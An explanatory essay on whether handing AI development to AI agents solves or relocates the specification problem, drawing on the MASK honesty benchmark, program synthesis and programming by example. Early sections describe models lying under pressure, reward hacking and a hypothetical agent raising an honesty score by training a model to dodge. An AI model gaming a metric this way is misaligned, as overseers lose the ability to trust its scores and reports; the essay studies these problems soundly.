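# Does delegating AI development to AI move the specification problem rather than solve it?

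## The question and the terms it depends on

AI development is the work of building and improving AI systems, which includes gathering data, training models, running experiments and testing the results. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and letting it work toward a goal in steps. Such an agent can write training code, run it, read the results and try again.

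The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so that it includes the outcomes a person wants and excludes the ones they do not want. It predates AI agents and troubled earlier attempts to automate programming. When an AI agent does the development work, somebody still has to tell it what to aim for and recognise whether it succeeded. People disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research remove this difficulty, reduce it, or leave it with people in another form.

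### What "more honest" could mean

Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a model more honest. The agent can retrain the model in many ways, and it needs a score to tell which of them worked. It could use the share of factual questions the model answers correctly, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that this measures what a model knows, and that a well-informed model can still state falsehoods on purpose.

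Their test scores accuracy and honesty separately. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers ask the model about the fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its "belief". They also give it a prompt that creates a reason to say something else, such as a request for a press statement that the true figure would undermine. A second language model extracts the figure from each answer. An item counts as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, and as an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the fact. The two scores can differ widely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 86% accuracy and 69% honesty for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

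A developer who picks honesty over accuracy must still decide how to count evasive answers. Ren and colleagues record them separately from lies, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Suppose a model faces 100 pressure prompts and states its belief in 45, dodges in 28 and lies in 27. Its score is 73%. Excluding the dodges from the count would give 45 out of 72, or about 63%, and crediting only plain statements of belief would give 45%. If the agent then trains the model to dodge wherever it used to lie, the first two scores rise to 100% and the third stays at 45%. Whether the agent did its job depends on whether the developer regards a dodge as honest, which the developer may never have considered.

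"More honest" can be read in other ways too. The same test looks only for false statements, so a model that leaves out an awkward truth passes. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) belong to a type that Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers. The paper treats deception, unsupported claims, hidden uncertainty and caving in to the user's opinion as four separate failures, and people choose a set of tests for each. "More honest" could mean an improvement on any of the four.

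### Intent, specification and two kinds of checking

Intent is what a person wants a system to do, including what the person has not put into words or has not yet decided. The developer above, for example, had no settled view about dodging. A specification is any statement of intent that someone can check work against, such as a logical formula, a set of examples or a written instruction. One common form is a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that each run a program on some input and compare the output with the expected one. Another is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

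A request is underspecified when several different products satisfy it and the person wants only some of them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs satisfy the request. A single test with the expected output for this list would rule one out.

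Checking includes both verification, which tests whether the product meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification expresses the intent. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with two questions from 1984 that many engineers still use: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, organises its chapter on trustworthy systems around the same division.

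Verification requires the product and the specification, both of which a machine can be given. Validation also requires the intent, which may exist only in somebody's head. This is why, as Lahiri writes, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that can determine whether an answer is right. A program can therefore pass every test, or be mathematically proved to meet its specification, and still not do what the user intended.

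Machine learning adds to this problem because training pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score. The score is usually a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. For example, benchmark scores stand in for competence, and passing tests stands in for working code (Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking is raising the score by means the designers did not intend, without achieving the goal. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a problem that developers must design their training tasks to prevent. The model that learned to dodge is a mild case. It exploited no bug, and it would satisfy anyone who looked only at the score.

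### Removed, reduced or moved

Delegating AI development to AI could remove the specification problem, so that nobody needs to state or check intent. It could reduce the problem, so that people state less and still get what they want. Or it could move the problem, so that people do less of the development work but must state or judge at least as much as before.

Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, made a similar distinction using household machines. The owner of a self-cleaning oven decides that the oven should be clean and presses a button, while the owner of a vacuum cleaner gets far more done than with a broom but still has to do the vacuuming. Rich and Waters expected automatic programming to resemble the vacuum cleaner. Even the oven falls a little short of removal in the strict sense, since someone has to want it clean and press the button. A system could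 fall far short of removal in that sense and still change how people work.

Removal would also be hard to demonstrate, because people can't know whether the results are right without checking them. The evidence would have to come from an audit outside the normal work. It would need to show that people who made only a vague request and accepted the result later inspected it closely and found that it suited them as well as a carefully specified product would have.

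Reduction is easier to observe. On tasks of the same kind and difficulty, people would write shorter instructions, answer fewer questions and make fewer corrections, and the share of unwanted products would not rise. The last condition is essential because a developer who stops reading the code also spends less time judging it, so a timesheet would look the same whether the work had been reduced or skipped.

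If delegation has moved the specification problem rather than solved it, people should spend fewer hours making things, but at least as many writing tests, reviewing output and repairing misunderstandings. Among the remaining errors, there should be fewer products that violate their specification and more that meet a bad specification.

Whether delegation reduces the specification problem depends on the amount of specification work rather than its share of the total, because the share can grow while the amount falls. Suppose a project once took 10 hours of specifying and 90 of coding, and now takes 5 of each. The people involved will truthfully say that specification has become the bottleneck, since it has gone from a tenth of the work to half, even though it takes half as long as before. The amount also depends on how much software people choose to build. Rich and Waters predicted that programmers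 would use most productivity gains to write larger programs, and a team that specifies ten times as much software with the same effort has reduced the difficulty per program but not in total. Some specification work may also be overlooked because it was done earlier. An agent that improves a benchmark score with no human help relies on the people who built the benchmark, perhaps years before and at another institution.

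### Two theses

One thesis is that automation takes over the means and leaves the ends with people. Even a machine that implemented every specification perfectly and at no cost would still need to be given one, and Rich and Waters argue that no specification of a real system is complete. Their example is a cash machine. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount, but that leaves out the layout of the screens, the response time, protection against fraud by the bank's own staff, and the right reaction to every possible fault in the card, the lines or the central computer. If the implementer exploited every gap, they say, there would be no practical limit to what the client would have to write down.

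A better optimiser makes the specification problem worse because it finds more of the gaps in the specification. Singapore AISI warns that even with one user whose preferences are clear and fixed, a small mistake in the specification can lead to unacceptable results if the system pursues the literal wording. With many users, there is also the question of whose intent counts, and better engineering does not settle disagreements among people. Handing validation to a second machine doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide what that machine should approve. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) argues that clear intent becomes scarcer as code becomes more abundant.

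The opposing thesis is that a capable enough system infers the ends too. The argument starts from the same cash machine. People commission cash machines without anyone writing the infinite document, because a competent engineer knows what banks want and fills in the rest. Rich and Waters drew this conclusion themselves. They wanted an automatic programming system to make reasonable assumptions about whatever was left open and to serve the spirit of the request, as a good colleague would. The obstacle they saw was knowledge, because a short description works only if the listener knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker. A general-purpose system would have to be an expert in every field. In 1992 they called that superhuman and saw no sign of it. Language models that have learned from text in nearly every field make that obstacle look much less permanent.

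The mechanism can be stated exactly. The system begins with a prior, an expectation about which products people are likely to want before it hears anything specific. It then updates on what the person says and does:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose that nine in ten people who ask a system to remove duplicates want it to keep one copy, and that the rest phrase the request the same way. The wording then doesn't show which group a user is in, so the system's best estimate stays at a 90% chance that the user wants one copy kept. If the user adds one example of the desired output, the system can be nearly certain. A system that can ask questions does better still, because it can ask only when the answer would change what it builds. In one family of such designs, called assistance games, the system treats the user's goal as unknown and learns about it while acting. On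 the second thesis, a good prior already contains much of what people now spell out by hand.

Lahiri objects that language models resolve ambiguity from patterns in their training data, with no grounding in what a particular user meant. The tenth user, who meant something else, gets a plausible program that does the wrong thing, with no warning. A defender of inference would reply that a better system notices the ambiguity and asks. That works when the user has an answer ready. It works less well for the developer who had never considered whether dodging is honest, because that developer has no settled preference to discover, and a leading question might create one. Singapore AISI identifies this as an unsolved problem for assistance games, because people's preferences can be malleable, incomplete, or formed only in the course of being asked.

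### The right comparison

Human projects do not have perfect instructions, so neither thesis should be tested against them. Rich and Waters describe how a company gets a new accounting system. A manager who knows only basic accounting writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert turns it into detailed requirements, a systems analyst turns those into a technical specification, and a programmer writes the code. The request can be short only because it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and the people who work from it fix those problems. They also go back to the manager, who learns from early versions what the company needs and changes the request.

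In ordinary research, too, a laboratory head who asks a group to make a model more honest has not specified the task. The group is relied on to choose a sensible meaning of "honest" and to check with the head when the choice matters. An AI system that needs some guidance and correction may therefore need no more than a good team does.

The example also shows that "people" is too coarse a term, and that we have to specify whose effort we are counting before we can answer the question. For the manager, the specification problem was mostly gone once there was an accounting expert to hand it to, though the company as a whole still had it. If an AI system replaced the expert and the analyst and did their jobs equally well, the manager would notice little difference, but the company would have handed over a large amount of specifying.

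### Five questions for each case

Rich and Waters compared automatic programming systems by asking what the user sees, how the system works and what it knows. Those questions describe the machine well but say little about the people around it. The evidence here comes from nine cases, which run from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from logical specifications, to the research agents of 2026. Five questions make them comparable:

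1. What did people have to state? This includes tests, benchmarks and examples that somebody prepared before the task began.
2. What did the machine supply? It may have found only the means, or it may also have filled gaps in the goal.
3. How did anyone know that the statement was right? A proof or a high score answers a question about verification, and this one is about validation.
4. Which errors survived? A product that breaks its specification points to a weak implementer, while a product that meets a bad specification points to the specification problem itself.
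5. Where did the human effort go? The answer has to cover everyone involved, including whoever built the benchmark and whoever found the mistakes afterwards.

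## Programs derived from logical specifications

In the late 1960s, researchers began to write specifications in logic of what a program should achieve and to have a machine derive the program, along with a proof that it met the specification. If the rules of derivation are sound, the program cannot violate its specification. Any remaining fault must come from the specification, so this early work largely isolates the specification problem from other problems.

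In 1962 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit from a logical formula that relates its inputs to its outputs. In 1969 Cordell Green and, separately, Richard Waldinger and R. C. T. Lee applied the idea to ordinary programs. They turned the specification into a theorem and gave it to a prover that used resolution, a rule of inference that combines two statements by cancelling a part that one asserts and the other denies. According to *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1977), these systems could produce programs that branch but were poor at forming loops. A loop needs a proof by mathematical induction, which was awkward to fit into resolution.

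### How a proof becomes a program

Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, brought resolution and induction together in one method, which they published in a journal in 1980. A specification in this method has a condition P on the input a, and a condition R that relates the input to the output z. To obtain a program, one proves:

for all a, if P(a), then for some z, R(a, z)

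The proof has to be constructive, which means that it must give a procedure for finding a suitable z, and that procedure is the program. A proof that only shows that the absence of such a z would lead to a contradiction is not enough.

The derivation builds a table. Each row holds either a known fact or a goal, and each goal has beside it the piece of program that would give the right output if the goal were true. Each reasoning step adds a row. The derivation ends when a row's goal is "true" and its piece of program uses only operations the programming language provides.

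Whole-number division makes a convenient example. Given a number a that is zero or more and a positive number b, the task is to find a quotient q and a remainder r such that:

a = bq + r, 0 ≤ r, and r < b

For a = 17 and b = 5 the answer is q = 3 and r = 2.

The derivation can begin with the simplest quotient, q = 0. The equation then reduces to r = a. The condition 0 ≤ r becomes 0 ≤ a, which holds by assumption. The condition r < b becomes a < b, which no prover can settle in advance because it depends on the numbers the user enters. The proof therefore splits into two cases. If a < b, the output is q = 0 and r = a. If not, the output has to be derived another way. The program needs a conditional that tests a < b when it runs.

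In the remaining case, a is at least as large as b. Induction lets the proof assume that the theorem already holds for every smaller value of a, provided that a cannot go on shrinking forever. The number a − b is smaller than a, because b is positive, and it is still zero or more. So there must be a q′ and an r′ such that:

a − b = bq′ + r′, 0 ≤ r′, and r′ < b

Adding b to both sides of the equation gives a = b(q′ + 1) + r′, so q = q′ + 1 and r = r′ will do. In the program, the assumption about a − b turns into a call of the same program on a − b, which programmers call recursion:

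divide(a, b) = (0, a) if a < b

divide(a, b) = (q′ + 1, r′) otherwise, where (q′, r′) = divide(a − b, b)

Given 17 and 5, the program calls itself on 12, then 7, then 2. Since 2 is less than 5, the last call returns quotient 0 and remainder 2. Each of the three earlier calls then adds one to the quotient, giving 3 remainder 2. Because *a* gets smaller with every call and cannot fall below zero, the induction is valid and the program always halts.

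DEDALUS, the working system in *Synthesis*, reached similar programs by rewriting the specification with transformation rules until only executable operations remained. It introduced a conditional when it could neither prove nor disprove a condition, and a recursive call when a subproblem was an instance of the original problem.

### Leaving out a condition

Suppose the person who specifies division forgets to write r < b. The derivation starts as before with q = 0 and r = a, and now it is already complete. The equation a = b·0 + a is true and 0 ≤ a holds by assumption, so nothing remains to be proved. The program is:

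divide(a, b) = (0, a)

Given 17 and 5, the division program derived without the condition r < b returns 0 remainder 17. The proof is valid, and the program meets its specification for every legal input. The correct program also meets this weakened specification, which accepts 0 remainder 17, 1 remainder 12, 2 remainder 7 and 3 remainder 2. But the useless program is the easiest to derive, because only the condition r < b made the case split and the induction necessary. A system that stops at the first proof it finds therefore need not search any further.

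The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the author forgets to require that b is positive, the theorem is false, because when b = 0 no number is both at least 0 and less than 0. No derivation can succeed, so the author at least learns that something is wrong. Manna and Waldinger excluded a similar case when they specified the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If both numbers are zero, every integer divides both, so there is no largest common divisor.

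Their specification of sorting can fail silently, as the one for division did. It requires the output list to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

To guard against such mistakes, Manna and Waldinger wanted a specification language close enough to ordinary mathematical thinking that people could read a specification and see that it was correct. That is reasonable for a formula with three conditions, but the reader still has to notice what is missing. In a 1985 paper on numerical programs, they wrote that a derived program needs no further testing if the specification "reflects our intentions correctly". Checking whether it does is part of validation.

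People also want things that none of these formulas mention, such as speed. The division program above would take a billion subtractions to divide a billion by one. DEDALUS produced three different algorithms for the greatest common divisor that all satisfy the same definition. Its designers were mostly unconcerned with efficiency.

### How far the systems got

DEDALUS had more than a hundred transformation rules, each a small program. Besides the three greatest common divisor algorithms, it could construct programs that find the remainder of a division, pick the largest element of a list, test whether a list is sorted, and form the union, intersection or Cartesian product of two sets. These programs are a few lines long. Manna and Waldinger called the system a laboratory tool, and it did not yet include their techniques for generalising a problem or constructing programs that change stored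 data.

The deductive method had no implementation when it was described in 1978. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) applied it on paper to a more substantial problem, deriving the procedure that theorem provers use to make two expressions match. More surprisingly, the 1985 paper's derivation of a square-root program arrived at binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the answer, although nothing in the specification suggested that technique. Even in these small domains, deduction could supply an algorithmic idea as well as routine detail.

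Later systems became more practical by being less automated or less general. In KIDS, which Douglas Smith developed at the Kestrel Institute in the 1980s, the user formalised the subject, chose a general plan such as divide and conquer, and selected optimisations, while the system carried out the deductions. Kestrel used it to derive scheduling programs for military transport. Amphion, a more specialised NASA system of the 1990s, assembled programs for planetary astronomers from an existing library of routines. Some of those programs helped to plan photography for the Cassini-Huygens mission to Saturn.

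For the programs DEDALUS built, the main difficulty was finding a derivation. Several rules could apply at each step, and the system had to back out of dead ends. Manna and Waldinger listed open questions such as how to recognise a hopeless proof attempt early and how far to generalise a subproblem. Faster computers and better provers can ease these difficulties. The specifications, by contrast, took almost no work. The greatest common divisor is the largest number that divides both inputs, a definition mathematicians had agreed on long before anyone tried to automate programming. Success or failure on these examples is therefore very weak evidence of how hard specification is in general.

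Manna and Waldinger themselves reported the objection that someone specifying an airline reservation system, an operating system or a spacecraft's guidance is unlikely to foresee the right behaviour in every situation. They traced the objection to earlier work by the computer scientist Robert Balzer. Other researchers tried different ways of communicating what they wanted, including examples of input and output.

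Somebody also had to write rules about each new subject before DEDALUS could handle it. This was a third kind of work, separate from proof search and from any particular request. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Barstow argued from experience with software for interpreting oil-well measurements that knowledge of the task domain matters at least as much as deduction. Writing down that knowledge takes a lot of work, but the result can be reused. An astronomer could give Amphion a short request because somebody else had already formalised the relevant geometry and described the routines. This leaves the astronomer with less to specify, and with enough users it can reduce the total work of specifying.

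### Filling the gaps in a request

Balzer (1975) wanted to serve non-programmers who would describe their problem in loose English. The test case in *Imprecise Program Specification* was a short description of a system that distributes incoming messages to offices. No parser of the time could handle the sentences, so Balzer's group translated them by hand into a structured form and was building a program to work out the rest from context.

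The program filled gaps in its instructions using Balzer's assumption that users are trying to be helpful, and that they leave something out only when it doesn't matter or when one reading seems obvious to them. For instance, one instruction was to replace all line feeds with spaces, but it didn't specify how many. The program treated the number as irrelevant and used two, which was harmless because a later instruction removed redundant spaces.

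Balzer's group also guessed wrong about the number of copies an office receives. According to the description, this number "is a function of" whether the office must act on the message or only needs the information. The group took this to mean that the number depended on nothing else, but it was meant to depend on other, unnamed things too. Balzer wrote that one could spot the resulting bug only by observing the program's behaviour. The example also contained a more ordinary bug, in which the program could use a value to control its flow before producing that value. An automatic analysis could find this bug without any knowledge of what the user wanted.

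Balzer concluded that testing would still be needed even if the coding stage produced only correct code, because the system might have misread the request before it wrote any. The paper describes specifying tasks at a human level as the major remaining barrier to society's effective use of computers. *Informality in Program Specifications* proposed that people should deliberately give partial descriptions and let a tool complete them from context. Ten years after the message example, Balzer reviewed fifteen years of work on automatic programming and still listed acquiring the specification and determining that it was the intended one as tasks alongside translating it into code.

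More formal notation fills some gaps in a specification, but not all. Rich and Waters describe in English a program that reads an octal number (one written with the digits 0 to 7). The description doesn't specify whether a minus sign may come first or what happens if the number is too large for the computer to store. Their diagram of the same program's states and transitions shows whether a minus sign is allowed, but still not what happens when the number is too large.

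### A new name for programming?

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme that the press called Star Wars. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the essays explaining his decision, he called automatic programming a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. In the oldest paper he knew of on the subject, from the 1940s, "automatic programming" meant that a programmer typed a short code and the machine punched the right holes in a paper tape. On this view, a specification is a program in a higher-level language. Parnas added that people make mistakes when they write specifications, just as they do when they write algorithms.

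The history is right, but it does not show that the difficulty only moves, because two texts can both be programs while one is far easier to write. Parnas grants that better languages reduced the detail programmers had to handle and made programs more reliable. Rich and Waters point out that Fortran, an early high-level language, greatly increased the number of scientists who could use a computer without hiring a programmer. Spreadsheets, which they also use as an example, let people get results by themselves by making the first version easier to specify. But people still had to keep up with changing needs, and maintaining a complex spreadsheet over the years is very much like maintaining a program.

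### What people learn by building

All of this assumes that a person could in principle write the specification before the work begins. William Swartout and Robert Balzer disputed that assumption in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), with two arguments. First, limits discovered during implementation can force a change in the specification. For example, a specification may call for a stack (a store from which the program always takes the most recently added item) of unlimited size, but if the programmer builds it from a fixed block of memory, its size is limited. Second, implementation can suggest additions. A programmer building a text editor's search command may find an existing pattern-matching routine that allows wild cards, and decide that the editor should offer them too.

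If people find out what they want partly by building, handing the building to a machine removes one way of finding out. How much is lost differs between the two arguments. In the first, a deductive system would find no proof that a fixed block of memory can serve as an unlimited stack. It would have to use another design or return to the person without a program, and the person would learn about the conflict. A system working from a loose request could impose a limit without reporting it. In the second, plain text search meets the specification, so the machine delivers it, and nobody comes across the routine that would have prompted the better idea. Delegation under a formal specification therefore preserves many of the corrections to the specification that building prompts, but tends to lose the additions.

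The natural reply is that fast prototypes restore what has been lost. The manager in Rich and Waters's accounting example learned from early versions, and Parnas observed that people often can't make the necessary decisions "until we can play with the system". In both accounts, people learn by using the product, which they need not have built. If a machine makes each version quickly and cheaply, the user can try five where a human team would have delivered one. Someone who uses the plain text search for a few days may well ask for wild cards.

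Berry and Wing (1984) lend this reply some support. They compared two methods that had produced good software, writing a specification first and building a prototype first. They suggested that both work because people are then thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they write the implementation. If so, building a prototype helped mainly by making people think about the problem, and a machine-made prototype could do the same. But a user who glances at the prototype and approves it has not thought the problem through even once. Faster building saves less human time than it appears to, because people still have to study each version for the prototypes to be useful.

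Some of the choices an automatic system makes won't show up however long the user tries out a prototype. For example, a stack limited to ten thousand items works perfectly in a demonstration that uses ten. Rich and Waters therefore wanted automatic systems to explain the assumptions they had added, so that users could correct those as well.

Missile defence software had to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it was needed. Parnas argued that a formal proof would be meaningless because there was no trustworthy specification to prove the software correct against. Engineers can write requirements in advance when they have built a similar system, but nobody had built one like this.

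## Programs inferred from examples

People who can't write a formula for what they want can often give examples of it. Someone who needs the surnames from a column of full names can type the first one or two and expect a colleague to do the rest. Inductive programming, also called programming by example, automatically constructs programs from such examples. The examples serve as the specification, but they almost always leave the request underspecified.

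The best-known product of this research is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described the method behind it. Gulwani had studied online help forums and found that spreadsheet users mostly explained their problems to experts by giving examples. In one exchange, a user wanted to extract a number from messy records. The expert's first two programs each failed on a kind of row the user hadn't mentioned, and the third worked. Such exchanges could take days. Gulwani's system replaced the expert and took less than a tenth of a second per round on average.

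### Keeping every program that fits

Gulwani's system can produce only programs in a small language for handling text. Each program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. It finds the text to copy by counting characters or matching patterns, such as "after the first comma". Programs can also use simple loops and conditions, for example to add the area code 425 to phone numbers that lack one. The small language keeps the search for a program fast, but it rules out some tasks. The 2011 system could not have learned to turn dates into days of the week from any number of examples, because no program in the language does that.

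Suppose a user gives the input "Ada Lovelace" and the output "Lovelace". Here are six of the programs that fit this example, with their outputs for two other names. A "word" is an unbroken run of letters.

| Program | Ada Lovelace | Mary Ann Evans | Olivia Newton-John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Lovelace | Evans | John |
| Second word | Lovelace | Ann | Newton |
| Everything after the first space | Lovelace | Ann Evans | Newton-John |
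| Everything after the last space | Lovelace | Evans | Newton-John |
| Last eight characters | Lovelace | nn Evans | ton-John |
| The fixed text "Lovelace" | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |

If the user adds that "Mary Ann Evans" should become "Evans", only the rules "last word" and "everything after the last space" remain. For "Olivia Newton-John", the first gives "John" and the second gives "Newton-John". If the list contains no hyphenated names, the user doesn't need to choose between them. Gulwani makes the same point about the forum exchange, where several variants of the expert's final program might have given the same results on every row the user had.

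The system keeps all the programs that fit, since a later example may eliminate any of them. Listing them all would take too long, so it stores the parts they share. There are 128 ways to cut the eight letters of "Lovelace" into consecutive pieces, but only 36 different pieces occur in them. For each piece, the system works out once which expressions could produce it. It also stores the possible starting points of a copied stretch separately from the possible end points. With 10 ways to describe the start and 10 to describe the end, 20 entries represent 100 expressions. When a second example arrives, the system builds the same kind of structure for it and keeps only the programs that appear in both. If there are none, it looks for a condition that tells the two inputs apart, such as whether a date contains slashes or hyphens.

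Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, studied how to pick the right program from the many that fit a user's examples. One user wanted to put "Mr." in front of each name in a column and gave "Mr. Roger" as the output for "Roger". Singh and Gulwani counted more than ten million programs that fit this one example. The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or a copy of a letter in "Roger". A program that copies the first letter in lower case would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

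To choose among these programs, the 2011 system used hand-written rules that favour simplicity. It preferred programs with fewer pieces, programs that copy text from the input over those that insert fixed text, and programs that find text by pattern over those that count characters. These rules rank the fixed text "Lovelace" and "last eight characters" low, but none of them ranks "last word" above "second word". Rows without an example can also help, according to *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012). The system can move a program down the list if the program gives no result on one of those rows, or gives one that looks unlike the user's examples.

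### When positive examples are not enough

When a user gives FlashFill "Lovelace" as the right output for a row, the example also rules out every other output for that row. People who describe a pattern often provide less information. They might list ten valid product codes but no invalid ones. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone cannot always identify the pattern a person has in mind, however many there are.

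In Gold's setting, the target is a set of strings. A learner sees members of the set one at a time, with repetitions allowed, and every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the set. It succeeds if its guess is correct from some point on and never changes, and it need not detect when it has reached that point. Gold proved that if the possible targets include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on all of them.

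To see why, suppose that a learner succeeds on every finite set, and consider the infinite set 0, 00, 000 and so on. If we show the learner 0 repeatedly, it must eventually guess the set that contains only 0. We then show it both 0 and 00 until it guesses the set of those two, then add 000, and continue in this way forever. Every string of zeros eventually appears, so the learner sees a proper presentation of the infinite set, but it changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the right answer. A learner that guesses "any number of zeros" early on has the opposite problem. If the target is only 0 and 00, no positive example will contradict that guess.

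A single negative example, such as 000, would correct the bolder learner. With both positive and negative examples, a learner can always guess the first candidate on a list that fits them. This works for any collection of sets if a computer can list the sets and check membership in each one.

Gold's proof presents the examples in an order designed to mislead the learner, whereas people usually choose examples to help. Balzer's program from the 1970s relied on users being helpful when it filled gaps in their instructions. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) tested a mathematical version of that assumption on regular expressions, which are compact patterns for describing text.

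One illustration has four possible patterns and four strings that can serve as examples. The user gives 0000 and 0010, which fit two of the patterns, "any string of 0s and 1s" and "two or more digits ending in 0". A system that checks only whether a pattern fits has to pick one of the two at random. But a user who meant "any string" could also have given 0111, which does not end in 0, so its absence is evidence for the narrower pattern. Under the model, the chance of these two examples, in this order, is about 16% if the user means the narrower pattern and 8% if the user means the broader one. The narrower pattern therefore gets about two-thirds of the probability. The model uses a better estimate of P(evidence | goal), but its prior still treats all the patterns as equally likely.

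Thirty people, most of them graduate students, then tried to convey patterns from a set of 350 to two systems. The first reasoned about the user's choice of examples, and the second picked at random among the patterns that fit. Gold's theorem does not strictly apply to a finite set of patterns, but the second system had a similar difficulty, because positive examples can never rule out the pattern "any string of 0s and 1s". Half of the participants could give only positive examples, and they succeeded on 57 of 60 tasks with the first system and 29 of 60 with the second. The other half could also give negative examples, and they succeeded on 59 of 60 tasks with the first system and 58 of 60 with the second. Overall, the median number of examples per task was 2 with the first system and 5 with the second.

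Reasoning about the user thus replaced negative examples, which participants found harder to think of. However, it took a lot of computation, because the system had to compare all 350 patterns with 2,047 possible strings. Vaithilingam and colleagues kept the language tiny so that the system would respond quickly enough.

### How much the user has to say

The prior also affects how much information a user must supply, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that 1,024 programs are possible and all are equally likely. A yes/no answer can at best eliminate half of them every time, so it takes 10 answers to single one out (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The information in one such answer is a bit. In general, singling out a program to which the prior assigns probability p takes about this many bits from the user:

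log₂(1/p)

If the prior instead gives the intended program a probability of one half, the system can ask whether that program is the intended one, and a single yes is enough to identify it.

Only users who want the program the prior favours get this saving. Suppose the prior spreads the other half of the probability evenly over the remaining 1,023 programs. A user who wants one of those answers no to the first question and then answers about 10 more. If half of all users want the favourite, the average falls from 10 answers to 6, but everyone else has to give about 11.

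Programs that behave identically on the user's data can count as one, with their probabilities added together. This is why a short list of simple names needs so little specification. Gulwani observed that a more expressive language helps users with complicated tasks but may require users with simple ones to supply more bits, because there are more programs to tell apart. A program that the language cannot express has zero probability, so no amount of information from the user will select it.

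An example can provide a lot of information or very little. Adding that "Alan Turing" becomes "Turing" rules out programs that always return "Lovelace" or take the last eight characters, but it doesn't distinguish "last word" from "second word", because the name has only two words. A user who doesn't know which programs still fit can easily give several examples that add almost no information.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of deciding on an answer. The developer who had never considered whether a dodge is honest might need a week to decide, even though conveying the decision takes only one bit.

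A better prior therefore reduces how much people have to specify, as long as they know what they want. A wrong prior causes errors without warning. Suppose that after seeing "Ada Lovelace", a system assigns a 99% probability to the user wanting the second word, so it fills in the column without asking. Mary Ann Evans becomes "Ann". The system's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake, because it comes from the same prior. A prior that favours the last word would work for most English names but would shorten Gabriel García Márquez, who has two surnames, to "Márquez". One more example would correct either system, but the user has to notice the error first.

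### Learning what people usually want

Singh and Gulwani replaced FlashFill's hand-written preferences with a ranking learned from data. They collected 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums and gave each task five examples. They labeled programs automatically, counting a program as correct if it fitted all five examples of a task and wrong if it fitted one but failed another. Training then adjusted feature weights so that, on as many tasks as possible, at least one correct program scored higher than every wrong one.

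The features include the length of a piece, whether the pieces next to it are fixed text, and how common a pattern is. No single feature is enough. A preference for treating very short pieces as fixed text would correctly handle the "r" in "Mr. Roger". But it would fail for a user who turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because the equally short "M" has to come from the name, or else Louis Johnson will become "M.Johnson". The learned ranking can also take into account that "M" is a capital letter and that people often want to extract the first capital.

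In one test, the researchers trained the ranking on 52 tasks and tried it on the other 123. It found a correct program from a single example in 91 of them, while the hand-written rules never did. The learned ranking needed all five examples for 4 tasks, compared with 72 for the hand-written rules. Across ten random splits of the tasks in the same proportions, the learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.49.

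The new ranking reduced specification work, because users supplied fewer examples for the same tasks. Other people had to supply examples in advance, but only 260, across 52 training tasks. The ranking saved about 2.7 examples on each later task, so after about a hundred tasks users would have saved as many examples as the training required, and Excel has millions of users. The researchers also had to design the features, but only once.

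However, the measure of success is fairly lenient. A program that fits all five examples counts as correct even if it would fail on other rows of the user's spreadsheet. The tasks also came from people who posted on forums or whose requests reached the Excel team, so a ranking trained on them will reflect those people's conventions. Because the test tasks came from the same sources, the test doesn't measure how well the ranking works for people with different conventions.

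### Asking the user

A system that keeps every program that fits the examples can also find where their outputs differ. Gulwani's prototype ran all of them on each row and highlighted the cells with more than one possible result. The user could then check those cells instead of the whole column. If all the programs give the same result for a row and the intended program is among them, that result is right.

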